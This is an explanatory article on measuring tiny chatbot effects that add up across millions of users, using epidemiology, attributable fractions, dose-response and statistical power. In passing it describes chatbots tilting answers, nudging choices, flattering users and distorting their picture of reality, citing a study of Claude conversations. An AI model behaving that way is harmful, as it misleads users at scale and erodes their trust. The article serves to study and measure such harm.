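# Measuring Small Effects of AI Systems That Add Up Across Millions of Users

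## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Some effects of an AI system on its users are too small to detect in any one person but add up to a large total because so many people use the system. They may change people's beliefs, decisions or health, for better or worse. Estimating the total is mostly a statistical problem, and many of the tools come from epidemiology, the study of how health and disease vary across populations. Epidemiologists have long studied exposures, such as air pollution, that raise each person's risk very little but reach nearly everybody.

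Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 2.00% of them would suffer some bad outcome, such as a certain kind of hospital admission, in a year if the chatbot did not exist. If the chatbot raises that yearly risk to 2.02%, it causes 20,000 extra cases a year, bringing the total from 2,000,000 to 2,020,000.

Nobody close to the cases could notice this increase. A user who has the bad outcome cannot tell whether she is one of the 20,000 or one of the two million who would have had it anyway. A clinic with 5,000 patients, all of them users, would expect 101 cases in a year instead of 100, but chance alone moves a count of that size by about ten in either direction. A company that offers the chatbot to 10,000 customers would expect 202 cases instead of 200.

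### How the total builds up

The total is a product of three numbers:

total effect = people reached × exposures per person × net effect per exposure

An exposure is one contact with the influence, usually one conversation or one answer. If each of the 100 million users has 200 conversations a year, that makes 20 billion conversations, so 20,000 extra cases amount to one per million conversations. This is the per-interaction effect, the average change in an outcome that one conversation causes. A safety tester who read a million transcripts would probably miss the one or so that led to an extra case, because the harm happens later and outside the conversation.

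The word "net" is there because the same chatbot may send one user to a doctor in time and talk another out of going. If it caused 50,000 cases and prevented 30,000, the net total would again be 20,000.

All three factors are uncertain, and the uncertainties multiply. If the true value of each could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, the true total could be anywhere from one-eighth of the estimate to eight times it. The number of people reached is the easiest to estimate, but counts of the same product's users can still differ by more than a third. Exposure varies widely from user to user. The net effect per exposure is the hardest to establish, and sometimes it is unclear whether the effect is harmful or helpful.

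The formula also gives the two-hundredth conversation the same effect as the first. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, part of a report from the Brussels think tank CFG, argues instead that effects which look limited in a single exchange can compound over time and across populations.

### Persuasion, error and nudge

Different things can produce a small effect per exposure. One is persuasion, which is a shift in belief. For example, a user asks a chatbot to explain a proposed sugar tax, and the answer gives slightly more space to the costs than to the benefits. Her support for the tax falls from 60 to 59 on a 100-point scale. She would not say she had changed her mind, and the shift can happen even if everything in the answer is true.

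An error is a wrong answer, such as a chatbot telling a user to wait four hours between two doses of a painkiller instead of the six on the leaflet. Most readers come to no harm, because they check the packet or happen to wait longer anyway, but a few do. An auditor who knows the right answer can count these errors in the chatbot's text, but not the readers who acted on them.

A nudge makes people slightly more likely to choose a particular option. Suppose a chatbot always lists the same bank first when users ask for three savings accounts. Everything it says about the banks is correct, but 34 in 100 users pick that bank, compared with 33 in 100 if the list were in random order. Detecting this effect requires comparing the choices of many users, because no single transcript would reveal it.

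In practice these kinds overlap. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used different categories. They rated 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude on whether each could distort a user's picture of reality, value judgments or actions. A wrong answer and a one-sided one could both fall under distortion of reality.

The mix of requests people make roughly indicates how much room each kind of small effect has. Practical advice, which gives the most scope for tilting a user's choice, is now the largest category of ChatGPT requests at 28.1%, according to Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Wrong answers would mainly occur in replies to requests for information, which make up about one in five consumer messages, according to Southern (2026) in *ChatGPT Data*. Neither share measures how many replies were tilted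 or wrong.

### Measuring a difference

Any claim about an effect is a comparison with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the AI system, including what they would have used instead. In the invented example, the counterfactual risk is 2.00%. Nobody can observe this risk directly, because the 100 million people used the chatbot.

The effect of a chatbot can depend greatly on what people would have used instead, which is often a rival chatbot. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, cites figures from the measurement firm Comscore on how Americans divide their prompts among seven assistants. Between January and June 2026, ChatGPT's share fell from 70% to 50%, while the share of Google's Gemini rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error, but a shift that large suggests that people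 change assistants readily. If one chatbot disappeared, many of its users would put the same questions to another and be influenced in much the same way. The effect of a single product could then be close to zero even if the effect of chatbots as a class was large.

Researchers estimate the counterfactual by finding comparable people who did not get the system. The difference between the two groups' mean outcomes is the average effect. If a group with the chatbot scores 69.6 on a 100-point wellbeing scale and a comparable group without it scores 70.0, the average effect is −0.4 points. The result would be the same whether every user lost 0.4 points or one user in 100 lost 40 points and the others lost nothing.

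Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide effects by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much the outcome varies between people. On many scales, about two-thirds of people lie within one SD of the mean. If wellbeing scores have an SD of 20 points, a drop of 0.4 points is 0.02 SD. Adult men's heights have an SD of roughly 7 centimetres, so a 0.02 SD change in height would be about 1.4 millimetres.

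Outcomes that either happen or do not happen need other measures:

- A percentage point is the unit for the gap between two percentages. Going from 2.00% to 2.02% is a rise of 0.02 percentage points, although in proportion to the starting level it is a rise of 1%.
- The risk difference is the risk among the exposed minus the risk among the unexposed. Here it is 0.02 percentage points, or two extra cases per 10,000 people.
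- The relative risk is the risk among the exposed divided by the risk among the unexposed. Here it is 2.02 / 2.00, or 1.01.

Multiplying the risk difference by the number of users gives the number of extra cases, but converting a relative risk also requires the baseline risk. Among 100 million users, a relative risk of 1.01 would mean 100 extra cases if the outcome normally affects one person in 10,000, and 20,000 if it normally affects one in 50.

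No study measures any of these quantities exactly. A confidence interval is the range of effects that remain reasonably possible given a study's data. Across many studies, about 95 in 100 of the usual 95% intervals will contain the true value. Suppose a trial with 15,000 people in each group happens to measure the true difference of 0.02 percentage points. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to +0.34 percentage points. For 100 million users, that means anything from 300,000 cases prevented to 340,000 cases caused. The researchers could truthfully report "no significant effect", but it would be a serious mistake to read this as "no effect".

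A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the invented chatbot, the claim might be that extra cases stay below 5,000 a year, or equivalently that the risk difference is below 0.005 percentage points.

### How many people, and how often

The largest real chatbots have about ten times as many users as the invented one. OpenAI said ChatGPT reached one billion weekly users in August 2026 and was citing 1.2 billion by late September, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Google reports monthly users. In July, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that the Gemini app had 950 million and that AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, had more than one billion. By late October he was saying that the Gemini app had reached one billion,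 according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

These figures can't be added together to get a total number of people, because someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted in both. Weekly and monthly figures also aren't directly comparable, since a person who opens an app once in a month counts as a monthly user but is missing from most of that month's weekly counts. Outside estimates can differ considerably from the companies' own. The News in Data reports that the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated 662 million monthly Gemini users in May 2026, while Google announced 900 million that month.

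Developers disclose much less about how often people use their products. Pichai said in July that Gemini's daily users had tripled in a year but did not give the number, and Alphabet's October results had no figure for daily use either. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The analysis uses a 0.1% sample of recent accounts and excludes anyone who sent nothing in the first 28 days, so it describes people who adopted the product. It also doesn't report how many messages they send a day, only how much that number grew.

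*What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that more than 700 million weekly users sent about 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day in mid-2025. That is roughly 25 messages per user per week. If that rate still held in September 2026, 1.2 billion people would be sending about 30 billion messages a week. The number of conversations is lower, since a conversation usually takes several messages, but these figures don't show how much lower.

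### Who could notice

The companies that deploy a model, its developer, and public bodies might be able to spot 20,000 extra cases, but each lacks part of the data.

A company that builds a chatbot into its own service sees only its own customers. There are many such companies. In a statement carried by CTV News in July 2026, OpenAI said its models reached more than two million businesses. Most of these companies will have too few users to distinguish even a much larger effect from chance, and every one of them could honestly report seeing no problem.

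The developer has logs of far more conversations, but a log ends when the user closes the chat. A study by Sharma and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, illustrates how much logs can reveal. They found a severe potential for distorting reality in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and signs of severe vulnerability in the user in about one in 300. They point out that even low rates mean meaningful absolute numbers at the scale on which people use AI. However, privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so in most cases they could rate what a conversation might lead to but could not check what it did lead to. The exceptions included some users who sent a message the chatbot had drafted and then came back to say they regretted it. Logs show this kind of harm only if the user returns and mentions it.

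Outsiders see even less. The usage statistics in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) cover accounts that individuals manage and leave out enterprise use and Codex, the company's coding tool. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that earlier campaigned on social media, assumes that developers analyse user welfare themselves and complains that they do not publish the data or the detailed methods. It also argues that emotional dependency and delusional thinking occur in people, so measuring them means following people over time. Flattery in a chatbot's answers is much easier to score, but it is a proxy for harm, and the easiest behaviours to score may not matter most.

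Public bodies have the opposite problem. A health ministry could count all 2,020,000 cases, but its records would normally not include who used a chatbot, or how much. It would see a rise of 1%, which a bad winter or a change in how hospitals code admissions could also produce. In CFG's view, regulators also miss harm that accumulates, because existing rules apply individual thresholds to individual systems.

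CFG notes that only the platforms hold detailed long-term data on individual social media users, and calls the resulting impasse political rather than scientific. For chatbots, the problem is probably scientific too. Linking a developer's logs to health records would match exposure to outcome for millions of people, which nobody can do now, but it would not show how those people would have fared without the chatbot. People who talk to a chatbot every night may differ from people who never do in how they sleep, how lonely they are and how ill they were to begin with. Such differences could easily produce a gap of 0.02 percentage points on their own.

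## Population arithmetic: when small risks add up and when they do not

The 20,000 extra cases in the invented example come from people who each face almost no extra risk. This pattern was central to the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose's thinking about prevention. His 1985 paper *Sick individuals and sick populations* illustrated it with Down's syndrome, which becomes more common as mothers get older. The condition affected 0.7 in 1,000 births to mothers under 30, compared with 13.1 in 1,000 at ages 40 to 44 and 34.6 in 1,000 after that. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies, and so 51% of the babies with Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 and over had 1% of all babies and 13% of those with the condition, so testing only this group would have missed 87% of cases.

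Rose concluded that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk. In 1981 he had described a related idea, the prevention paradox, in which a measure that does a population a great deal of good may do very little for each person who takes part. For example, most people who wear a seat belt would have come to no harm that year without it. Harm can also be large across a population when the risk to each person is small. In a trial Rose cited, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one patient in 1,000 a year. He warned that risks this low may be hard or impossible to detect, even when they determine whether a mass programme does more good than harm.

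### Causes of cases and causes of rates

Rose also distinguished between why one person falls ill and why a population has a high rate of illness. He compared the blood pressure of middle-aged men among Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Blood pressure varied about as much between individuals in both groups, but the whole London distribution was shifted higher. A researcher could fully explain why some Londoners had higher blood pressure than others and still not know why high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads.

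An exposure that reaches everyone is the hardest to identify. If everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, Rose wrote, comparisons of sick and healthy people would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* cites a study of British civil servants in which 95% of lung cancer deaths were among smokers, but age, smoking and job level explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in those deaths. The two figures are compatible because most smokers do not die of lung cancer. Similarly, once nearly everyone uses a chatbot, comparing users who have a bad outcome with users who don't will mostly show who was susceptible to begin with.

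*How many future dementia cases would be missed* (Walsh, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested Rose's arithmetic on dementia. It applied five published prediction methods to 30,387 people from Norfolk, England, with up to 29 years of linked health records. Even with the most successful method, the fifth of people at highest risk accounted for only 31.9% of later cases. This is partly because the predictions were weak. In the highest-risk tenth, at most 235 people in 1,000 developed dementia, compared with 125 in 1,000 overall. A more accurate test would find more of the cases in a smaller group. The study also doesn't show whether any measure aimed at everyone would have prevented the cases that screening missed.

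The label "low risk" can also mislead. Turner, Pisani and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention*, re-examined Swedish data on 48,649 people admitted to hospital after a suicide attempt. A group with lower risk than some others made up 83.8% of the patients and 74.4% of those who later died by suicide. Most of the deaths came from this group because most of the patients were in it. But 10.5% of the group died by suicide during follow-up, a substantial risk that is close to the average of about 12% for all the patients.

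Whether to protect everyone or only those at high risk depends on where the cases arise and how far a population's average risk can be moved. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, a comparison of anti-smoking measures, notes that targeting can be more efficient when many cases come from a high-risk group. *Will Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Widen Health Inequalities?* (Capewell and Graham, 2010) cites UK estimates that treating everyone with at least a 20% chance of a heart attack or similar event within ten years, a quarter of the population, might cut cardiovascular deaths by 17%. By the same estimates, cutting cholesterol and smoking by 5% across the country would reduce deaths by about 26%. An earlier analysis by Manuel and colleagues favoured treating people at high risk, but it assumed that cholesterol would fall by only 2% across the population. Capewell and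 Graham point to falls of 10% to 18% elsewhere.

The chatbot's 20,000 extra cases could come from a 0.02-percentage-point rise in risk for all 100 million users, or from a two-percentage-point rise for one million vulnerable users. Only in the second case could the developer prevent most of the harm by protecting a small group.

### Moving a whole distribution

In a large population, a small change in the average can substantially change the number of people with extreme scores. Suppose scores on a depression questionnaire follow a normal distribution, and doctors investigate the 2.275% of people who score more than 2 SD above the mean. If a chatbot raises every user's score by 0.01 SD, the cut-off is 1.99 SD above the new mean, and 2.330% of users exceed it. Among 100 million users, that is about 54,500 more people.

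The result depends on the cut-off. At 1 SD, the shift would push about 243,000 more people over the line, a rise of 1.5%. At 3 SD, it would push only 4,500 more people over, but that is a rise of 3.3%. Extreme outcomes are rarer, but a given shift increases them by a larger proportion. A shift of only about 0.004 SD would raise the share above a cut-off from 2.00% to 2.02%, as in the invented example.

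Each of the 54,500 people moved from just below the line to just above it, a change of 0.01 SD that none of them would feel, so it would be wrong to treat them all as newly ill. The count matters only if the risk of harm rises with the score, as it does for cholesterol. *Plasma cholesterol concentration and death from coronary heart disease* (Rose and Shipley, 1986) related the cholesterol levels of 17,718 middle-aged men to deaths over the next ten years and found that risk rose continuously over the whole range. When risk rises this way, a small shift does some harm even to people well below any cut-off. Rose calculated from American data that lowering everybody's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure.

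The calculation also assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount. Rose and Day found support for this when they compared the average in different populations with the share of people at the unhealthy extreme. The correlation was 0.97 for alcohol intake, 0.94 for body mass index, 0.85 for blood pressure and 0.78 for sodium intake, where 1 would be a perfect match. But these are differences between whole societies, and they don't establish that a single new influence would shift everyone equally. The same average shift would produce many more cases if a chatbot affected only people already close to the cut-off, and might produce none if it affected only people far below it.

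### The population-attributable fraction

Epidemiologists often express a total as a population-attributable fraction, the share of all cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. Let r be the risk among unexposed people, RR the relative risk and p the share of the population exposed. The average risk in the whole population is then:

(1 − p) × r + p × RR × r = r × [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Without the exposure, everyone's risk would be r, so the excess is r × p(RR − 1). Dividing the excess by the average risk removes r:

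attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

According to *Population attributable fraction* (Rezende and Eluf, 2016), Morton Levin published this formula in 1953. In the invented example, RR is 1.01 and all 100 million people are exposed, so the fraction is 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1%. If only 30% of them used the chatbot, the fraction would be 0.003 / 1.003, or about 0.3%, which is 6,000 of 2,006,000 cases.

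Levin's formula is easy to misuse because the relative risk put into it often reflects confounding, meaning that some other factor makes people more likely both to use the chatbot and to have the bad outcome. Suppose 30% of people use the chatbot but account for 40% of cases, mainly because people who are already ill use it more. Comparing users with non-users without adjustment gives a relative risk of about 1.56, which the formula turns into an attributable fraction of 14.3%. If the true relative risk, after adjusting for prior illness, is 1.01, nearly all of that 14.3% comes from confounding.

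Levin's formula is also slightly off with the adjusted figure of 1.01. It gives 0.30%, which is too low because users make up a larger share of cases than of the population. For confounded data, Rezende and Eluf recommend multiplying the share of cases who were exposed by (RR − 1) / RR. Here that is 0.4 × 0.01 / 1.01, or about 0.40%.

Attributable fractions for different causes can also add up to more than 100%. Suppose that, of 100 accidental overdoses, 60 required both a wrong answer from a chatbot and the absence of a leaflet that would have corrected it, 20 required only the wrong answer, and 20 required only the missing leaflet. Correct answers would have prevented 80 cases, and so would leaflets in every packet. The attributable fraction is correctly 80% for each cause, but 60 of the cases count towards both, so the fractions can't be used to divide blame between the chatbot's developer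 and the drug company.

Another assumption is that nothing replaces an exposure when it is removed. Rezende and Eluf estimated that about 9.6% of cardiovascular deaths in Brazil would not occur if people ate the recommended minimum of vegetables. They used an international review's figure of a 4% lower death rate for each additional daily serving. The estimate depends on the assumption that the vegetables themselves lower the risk, and it does not specify what people would stop eating to make room for them.

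Chatbots have the same problem. The 2.00% baseline in the invented example already accounts for what people would have used instead, but a comparison with people who use no chatbot would not. If a relative risk of 1.01 came from such a comparison, and four in five users would switch to a rival with the same effect, withdrawing the product would prevent about 4,000 cases, not 20,000.

### Dose and response

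Researchers can usually measure a harmful effect only among people with high exposure. To estimate the total harm, they then have to assume how large the effect is at the much lower exposures most people have. The dose-response curve describes how the size of the effect changes with the amount of exposure.

Suppose a study finds that people who have 2,000 conversations a year with the chatbot face an extra risk of 0.2 percentage points. The typical user has 200. For simplicity, assume that all 100 million users have exactly that many. The study fits any of the following curves:

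| Shape of the curve | Assumption | Extra risk at 200 conversations | Extra cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each conversation adds the same risk | 0.02 points | 20,000 |
| Threshold | Nothing happens below 500 conversations | 0 | 0 |
| Saturating | Half of the maximum effect comes from the first 200 | 0.11 points | 110,000 |

Every row uses the same data, so the answer depends on the choice of curve. A study of people with around 200 conversations a year would help, but the effect on them could easily be too small to detect. More data on heavy users would not help much.

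Even if each person has a threshold, there is some theoretical reason to doubt that the population has one. People differ in how much bad advice or distress they can take before something goes wrong. If their limits are spread widely enough, some people will always be just short of theirs, and a small addition will push a few of them over. The chatbot also adds to existing influences, such as friends and websites. Any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so the effect of a small addition should be roughly proportional to its size. But the slope there may be very different from the slope among heavy users, and could be close to zero.

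### The dispute over collective dose

Radiation experts have argued for decades about whether to multiply tiny doses by large populations. Most radiation protection uses the linear no-threshold model, in which any extra dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. *Estimating radiation-induced cancer risks at very low doses* (Brenner and Sachs, 2006) explains that the risks from doses of about one millisievert or less are too small to estimate directly, so researchers measure the effect at a higher dose and extrapolate in a straight line to lower doses.

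On that model, the number of cases depends only on the collective dose, which is the sum of everyone's doses. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007) assumes a linear response at low doses and puts the combined harm from cancer and heritable effects at around 5% per sievert. The commission's recommendations underlie most national radiation rules. If 100 million people each receive 10 microsieverts, roughly what natural background radiation delivers in a day or two, the collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts and the model gives 50 cases.

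In the same document, ICRP accepts the linear assumption for adding up doses and managing exposure, but says people should avoid that sum, which calculates cancer deaths from trivial individual doses. *Use of dose quantities in radiological protection* (Harrison, Balonov and colleagues, 2021) repeated the warning on ICRP's behalf, saying that the uncertainties are so large that case counts from extremely low exposures of very large populations are "more misleading than informative". It still describes collective dose as useful for comparing ways of protecting workers, or for judging whether an exposed population needs medical follow-up.

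Others think this gives up too much. Sumner and Gilmour accept that ordinary variation in cancer rates would hide a small increase, but they point out that if there is no threshold, even small doses can cause some premature deaths when enough people receive them. *In defence of collective dose* (Fairlie and Sumner, 2000), a response to earlier proposals to restrict the measure, argued that the linear model implies adding very small doses together. It also objected on moral grounds to looking only at individual doses and ignoring the risk to society.

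The critics and the Commission both have valid objections: people can easily mistake a total nobody calculates for zero, and "50 cases" sounds like a forecast even though the evidence cannot rule out zero cases. There is evidence of extra leukaemia and thyroid cancer at doses below 100 millisieverts, but 100 millisieverts is 10,000 times the dose in the example. Giving a range that includes zero, and the assumption behind each end, would probably answer most of both objections.

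The choice of curve also affects how radiation is regulated. American nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories have had to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", even when it is already under the legal limit. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) explains that this principle, known as ALARA, rests on the linear no-threshold model. If there were a threshold, reducing a dose that was already below it would achieve nothing. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was proposing to drop ALARA while keeping the limits. The commission's chairman said this would remove ambiguity without changing exposure standards. However, a limit on each person's dose does not limit the total dose across a population, because the limit is the same whether ten people or ten million are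 exposed.

Estimates for chatbots have a weaker basis than estimates for radiation. Physicists can measure a dose in sieverts, and the effects of large doses are well established. A conversation is a much poorer unit, because a conversation about a recipe counts the same as one about stopping a medicine.

### Air pollution, a small risk that scientists accepted

Air pollution is an example of a small relative risk that scientists have established as causal. Long-term exposure to fine particles (those less than 2.5 micrometres across) raises the risk of death by roughly 8% for every 10 micrograms per cubic metre of air. If everyone in a country with a million deaths a year breathed air that was dirtier by that amount, the extra pollution would account for 0.08 / 1.08, or about 7.4%, of those deaths, which is about 74,000. The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates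 the toll of different risks, attributes around four million deaths a year to outdoor fine particles.

A single day's pollution has an even smaller effect. Liu and colleagues (2019) compared daily deaths and pollution in 652 cities and found that deaths rose 0.68% for each extra 10 micrograms of fine particles. That is a relative risk of about 1.007, lower than the 1.01 in the invented example. Because they compared each city with itself on different days, differences in smoking or poverty between cities could not explain the result.

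Several other kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion. In the Harvard Six Cities study, Dockery and colleagues (1993) followed about 8,000 American adults for 14 to 16 years. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after adjustment for smoking and other differences. Pope and colleagues (1995) found a gap of 17% in a study of more than 500,000 people. Both results were controversial, so the Health Effects Institute, which is funded by the US government and the motor industry, commissioned an independent reanalysis. It largely confirmed both results in 2000.

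A strike in the 1980s also created something close to an experiment. It closed a steel mill in Utah for about a year, and children's hospital admissions for respiratory illness were at least twice as high in winters when the mill was running. Laboratory work on animals and volunteers suggested how particles could damage the heart and lungs. By 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency had concluded that fine particles cause deaths.

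Chatbot researchers have few of the advantages that air pollution researchers have. Air monitors recorded exposure for whole cities, whether or not anyone was studying health, but developers hold the records of who talked to a chatbot about what. People also have little control over the air on a given day, but they choose when to consult a chatbot, and may do so most when something is already wrong.

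### When the effects really add up

Multiplying an effect per conversation by billions of conversations gives the right total only if the effects do not cancel each other out, do not level off as they accumulate, and are not offset by what the system replaces.

A single model that gives millions of people the same slanted answer is likely to push them in the same direction, because its errors are correlated across users. The effects of personalised answers are harder to predict. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf, 2026) applies Rose's ideas to AI systems that write health messages for individuals. Such systems can infer things a user hasn't mentioned and write another tailored message at almost no cost, so they can reach a whole population, as a public health campaign does, without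 telling everyone the same thing. The average effect of all those messages may be a poor guide to what any particular group was told.

Opposite effects can cancel in the average and still change the number of people harmed. Suppose the chatbot raises the depression scores of half its users by 0.1 SD and lowers those of the other half by the same amount, regardless of how depressed they were before. A study that measured only the mean would find no effect, but about 54,000 more people in 100 million would end up above the 2 SD cut-off, almost exactly as many as if everyone's score had risen by 0.01 SD. More people cross the cut-off going up than coming down because a bell curve has more people just below the cut-off than just above it.

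Saturation can lead to an overestimate. In the invented example, 20 billion conversations cause one extra case per million conversations. If the whole effect came from each user's first 20 conversations of the year, those conversations would cause ten extra cases per million. A researcher who measured only those early conversations and applied their rate to all 20 billion would get 200,000 cases, ten times the true number. Effects that fade between conversations cause a similar problem.

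A chatbot that makes harmful mistakes can still reduce total harm if it replaces a worse source. Suppose it gives a wrong answer to 3% of questions about medicines, while the websites people would otherwise have read are wrong 4% of the time. If the mistakes are equally dangerous and equally likely to be believed, the chatbot would reduce the total harm to its users, even though an auditor could find thousands of harmful answers. This comparison still leaves out effects on people who never used the chatbot.

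## What size of effect a study can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It depends on how large the effect is compared with the differences that chance produces. Even if a chatbot had no effect, people who used it and people who didn't would have slightly different average scores, because one group would by chance include a few more unhappy people. The typical size of this chance difference is the standard error. For two groups of n people each and an outcome measured in SD units, it is √(2/n), so 5,000 people per group give a standard error of 0.02 SD.

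Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when there is no effect. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, a study would reach significance only about half the time, because its estimate is as likely to fall short of the truth as to exceed it. The usual target is 80% power, which requires the true effect to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting the effect, d, equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

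n per group = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

| True effect | Same effect on a wellbeing scale with an SD of 20 points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 2 points | about 1,570 |
| 0.01 SD | 0.2 points | about 157,000 |
| 0.001 SD | 0.02 points | about 15.7 million |

Because the formula squares d, an effect one-tenth the size requires 100 times as many people.

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the risk. The formula becomes:

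n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a rise in risk from 2.00% to 2.02% with 80% power requires about 7.7 million people per group. A trial with 1,570 people per group would have 80% power only if the chatbot raised the risk to about 3.65%, which would mean 1.65 million extra cases a year among its 100 million users.

### What changes the numbers

Researchers need fewer people if they also measure the outcome before the study starts. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score removes about half the variance, and the study needs about half as many people. Measuring the outcome several times also helps, because day-to-day fluctuations partly average out. With four measurements that correlate at 0.5 with one another, a study needs about 63% as many people as with one. These reductions in sample size are usually smaller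 for rare events, which earlier data seldom predict well.

Clustering, where researchers give a system to whole schools, clinics or towns, also increases the sample a study needs. Academics who ran field experiments from the mid-1990s onwards frequently used such designs, according to *The Practicalities of Running Randomized Evaluations*. People in the same town resemble one another, so each extra person from that town adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people per cluster and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between clusters. For towns of 10,000 people, an ICC of only 0.001 multiplies the sample by about 11. The trial of the invented chatbot would then need about 85 million people in each of its two groups, or 170 million in total, which is more users than the chatbot has.

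Dropout has a more modest effect on power. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, surveyed 7,393 people in the first wave of an experiment on partisan news and 4,526 in the third. At that rate, a study would have to recruit about 2,570 people per group to finish with 1,570. (They also concluded that testing whether repeated doses add up would take an unrealistic number of respondents.)

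If only half the people offered a chatbot use it, the average effect across the group halves, and the study needs four times as many people to detect it. The same happens if 80% of one group and 30% of the other use it, since the groups still differ by only 50 percentage points. Leaving non-users out of the analysis would reintroduce confounding.

Researchers also tend to expect larger effects than they find. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared specialists' forecasts of the effects of nudges with trial results. The specialists expected the average nudge to increase the target behaviour by 4.98 percentage points, but the average increase in the trials was 1.61. A study with 80% power to detect the expected effect would have about 15% power to detect the actual one.

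### How small studies exaggerate

A study with low power will probably miss a real effect, and if it finds one, the estimate is likely to be much too large, because only estimates far from zero count as significant. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposed calculating two quantities for any study. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of its significant estimates divided by the true effect. The sign error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. At 80% power, the exaggeration ratio is 1.12 and sign errors almost never happen. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and sign errors below about 10%.

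A study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, compared with 48% for everyone else. The standard error was 3.3 percentage points, so an observed difference had to be at least about 6.5 points to be statistically significant. Most known influences on the sex ratio at birth shift it by around one point or less. If the true difference were 0.3 points, statistically significant estimates would be 25 times too large on average, and about 40% of them would have the wrong sign.

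A study of the invented chatbot would have the same problem. Suppose researchers compare 15,000 users with 15,000 people without access. The standard error is 0.16 percentage points, so a difference must reach about 0.32 points to be significant, 16 times the true effect of 0.02. About one such study in 20 would get a significant result. Of those, 36% would wrongly show the chatbot preventing harm, and the average estimate, ignoring direction, would be about 19 times the true effect. A newspaper could then cite a significant finding to report that the chatbot causes or prevents more than 300,000 cases a year.

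*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that there are better remedies than these calculations, namely testing against a minimum effect instead of zero and adjusting estimates for selective reporting. Lakens (2025) was surprised that Gelman described the calculations as mainly of rhetorical value and not a method he would use in practice, given how firmly the 2014 article recommended them. Both sides agree that selecting significant results inflates estimates, but they disagree about what researchers should calculate. Psychologists seem to be producing fewer shaky findings. Science's *'A Big Win'* describes an analysis of 240,355 papers in which "fragile" results, a possible sign of small samples or poor research practices, became substantially less common between 2004 and 2024.

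### Why pooling does not remove a shared bias

Combining many small studies reduces random error. A hundred trials with 1,570 people per group have about the same precision as one trial with 157,000 per group, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.01 SD. But combining studies doesn't reduce an error that all the trials share. Suppose the true effect is 0.01 SD, and every trial overstates it by 0.02 SD because participants guess what the researchers hope to find. The pooled estimate would be about 0.03 SD, three times the true effect, with a narrow 95% interval of roughly 0.023 to 0.037.

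Selective publication is a common source of shared bias. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 experiments on nudges, of which 261 were significant at the 5% level, according to *Adaptive procedures for boundary FDR control* (2026). *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) models both selective publication and p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result). It puts the average published effect at 0.531 SD and the corrected average at 0.171 SD. An earlier correction by a different method gave between 0.04 and 0.11 SD. The two corrections differ by at least 0.06 SD, which is several times the 0.01 SD effect that a chatbot study might try to detect.

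### Experiments large enough to see tiny effects

A few companies have run single experiments on hundreds of thousands or millions of people. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from users' news feeds. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results for 689,003 people, with about 155,000 in each condition. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in 1,000. The effect was 0.02 SD, with a 95% interval of about 0.013 to 0.027, calculated from the test statistic.

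The same users' share of negative words rose by 0.04 percentage points. The paper reports this effect as 0.001 SD and argues that even an effect that small matters at Facebook's scale. But the paper's test statistic implies an effect of about 0.01 SD, with an interval of 0.003 to 0.017. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.001 SD would have required about 100 times as many people as the experiment included.

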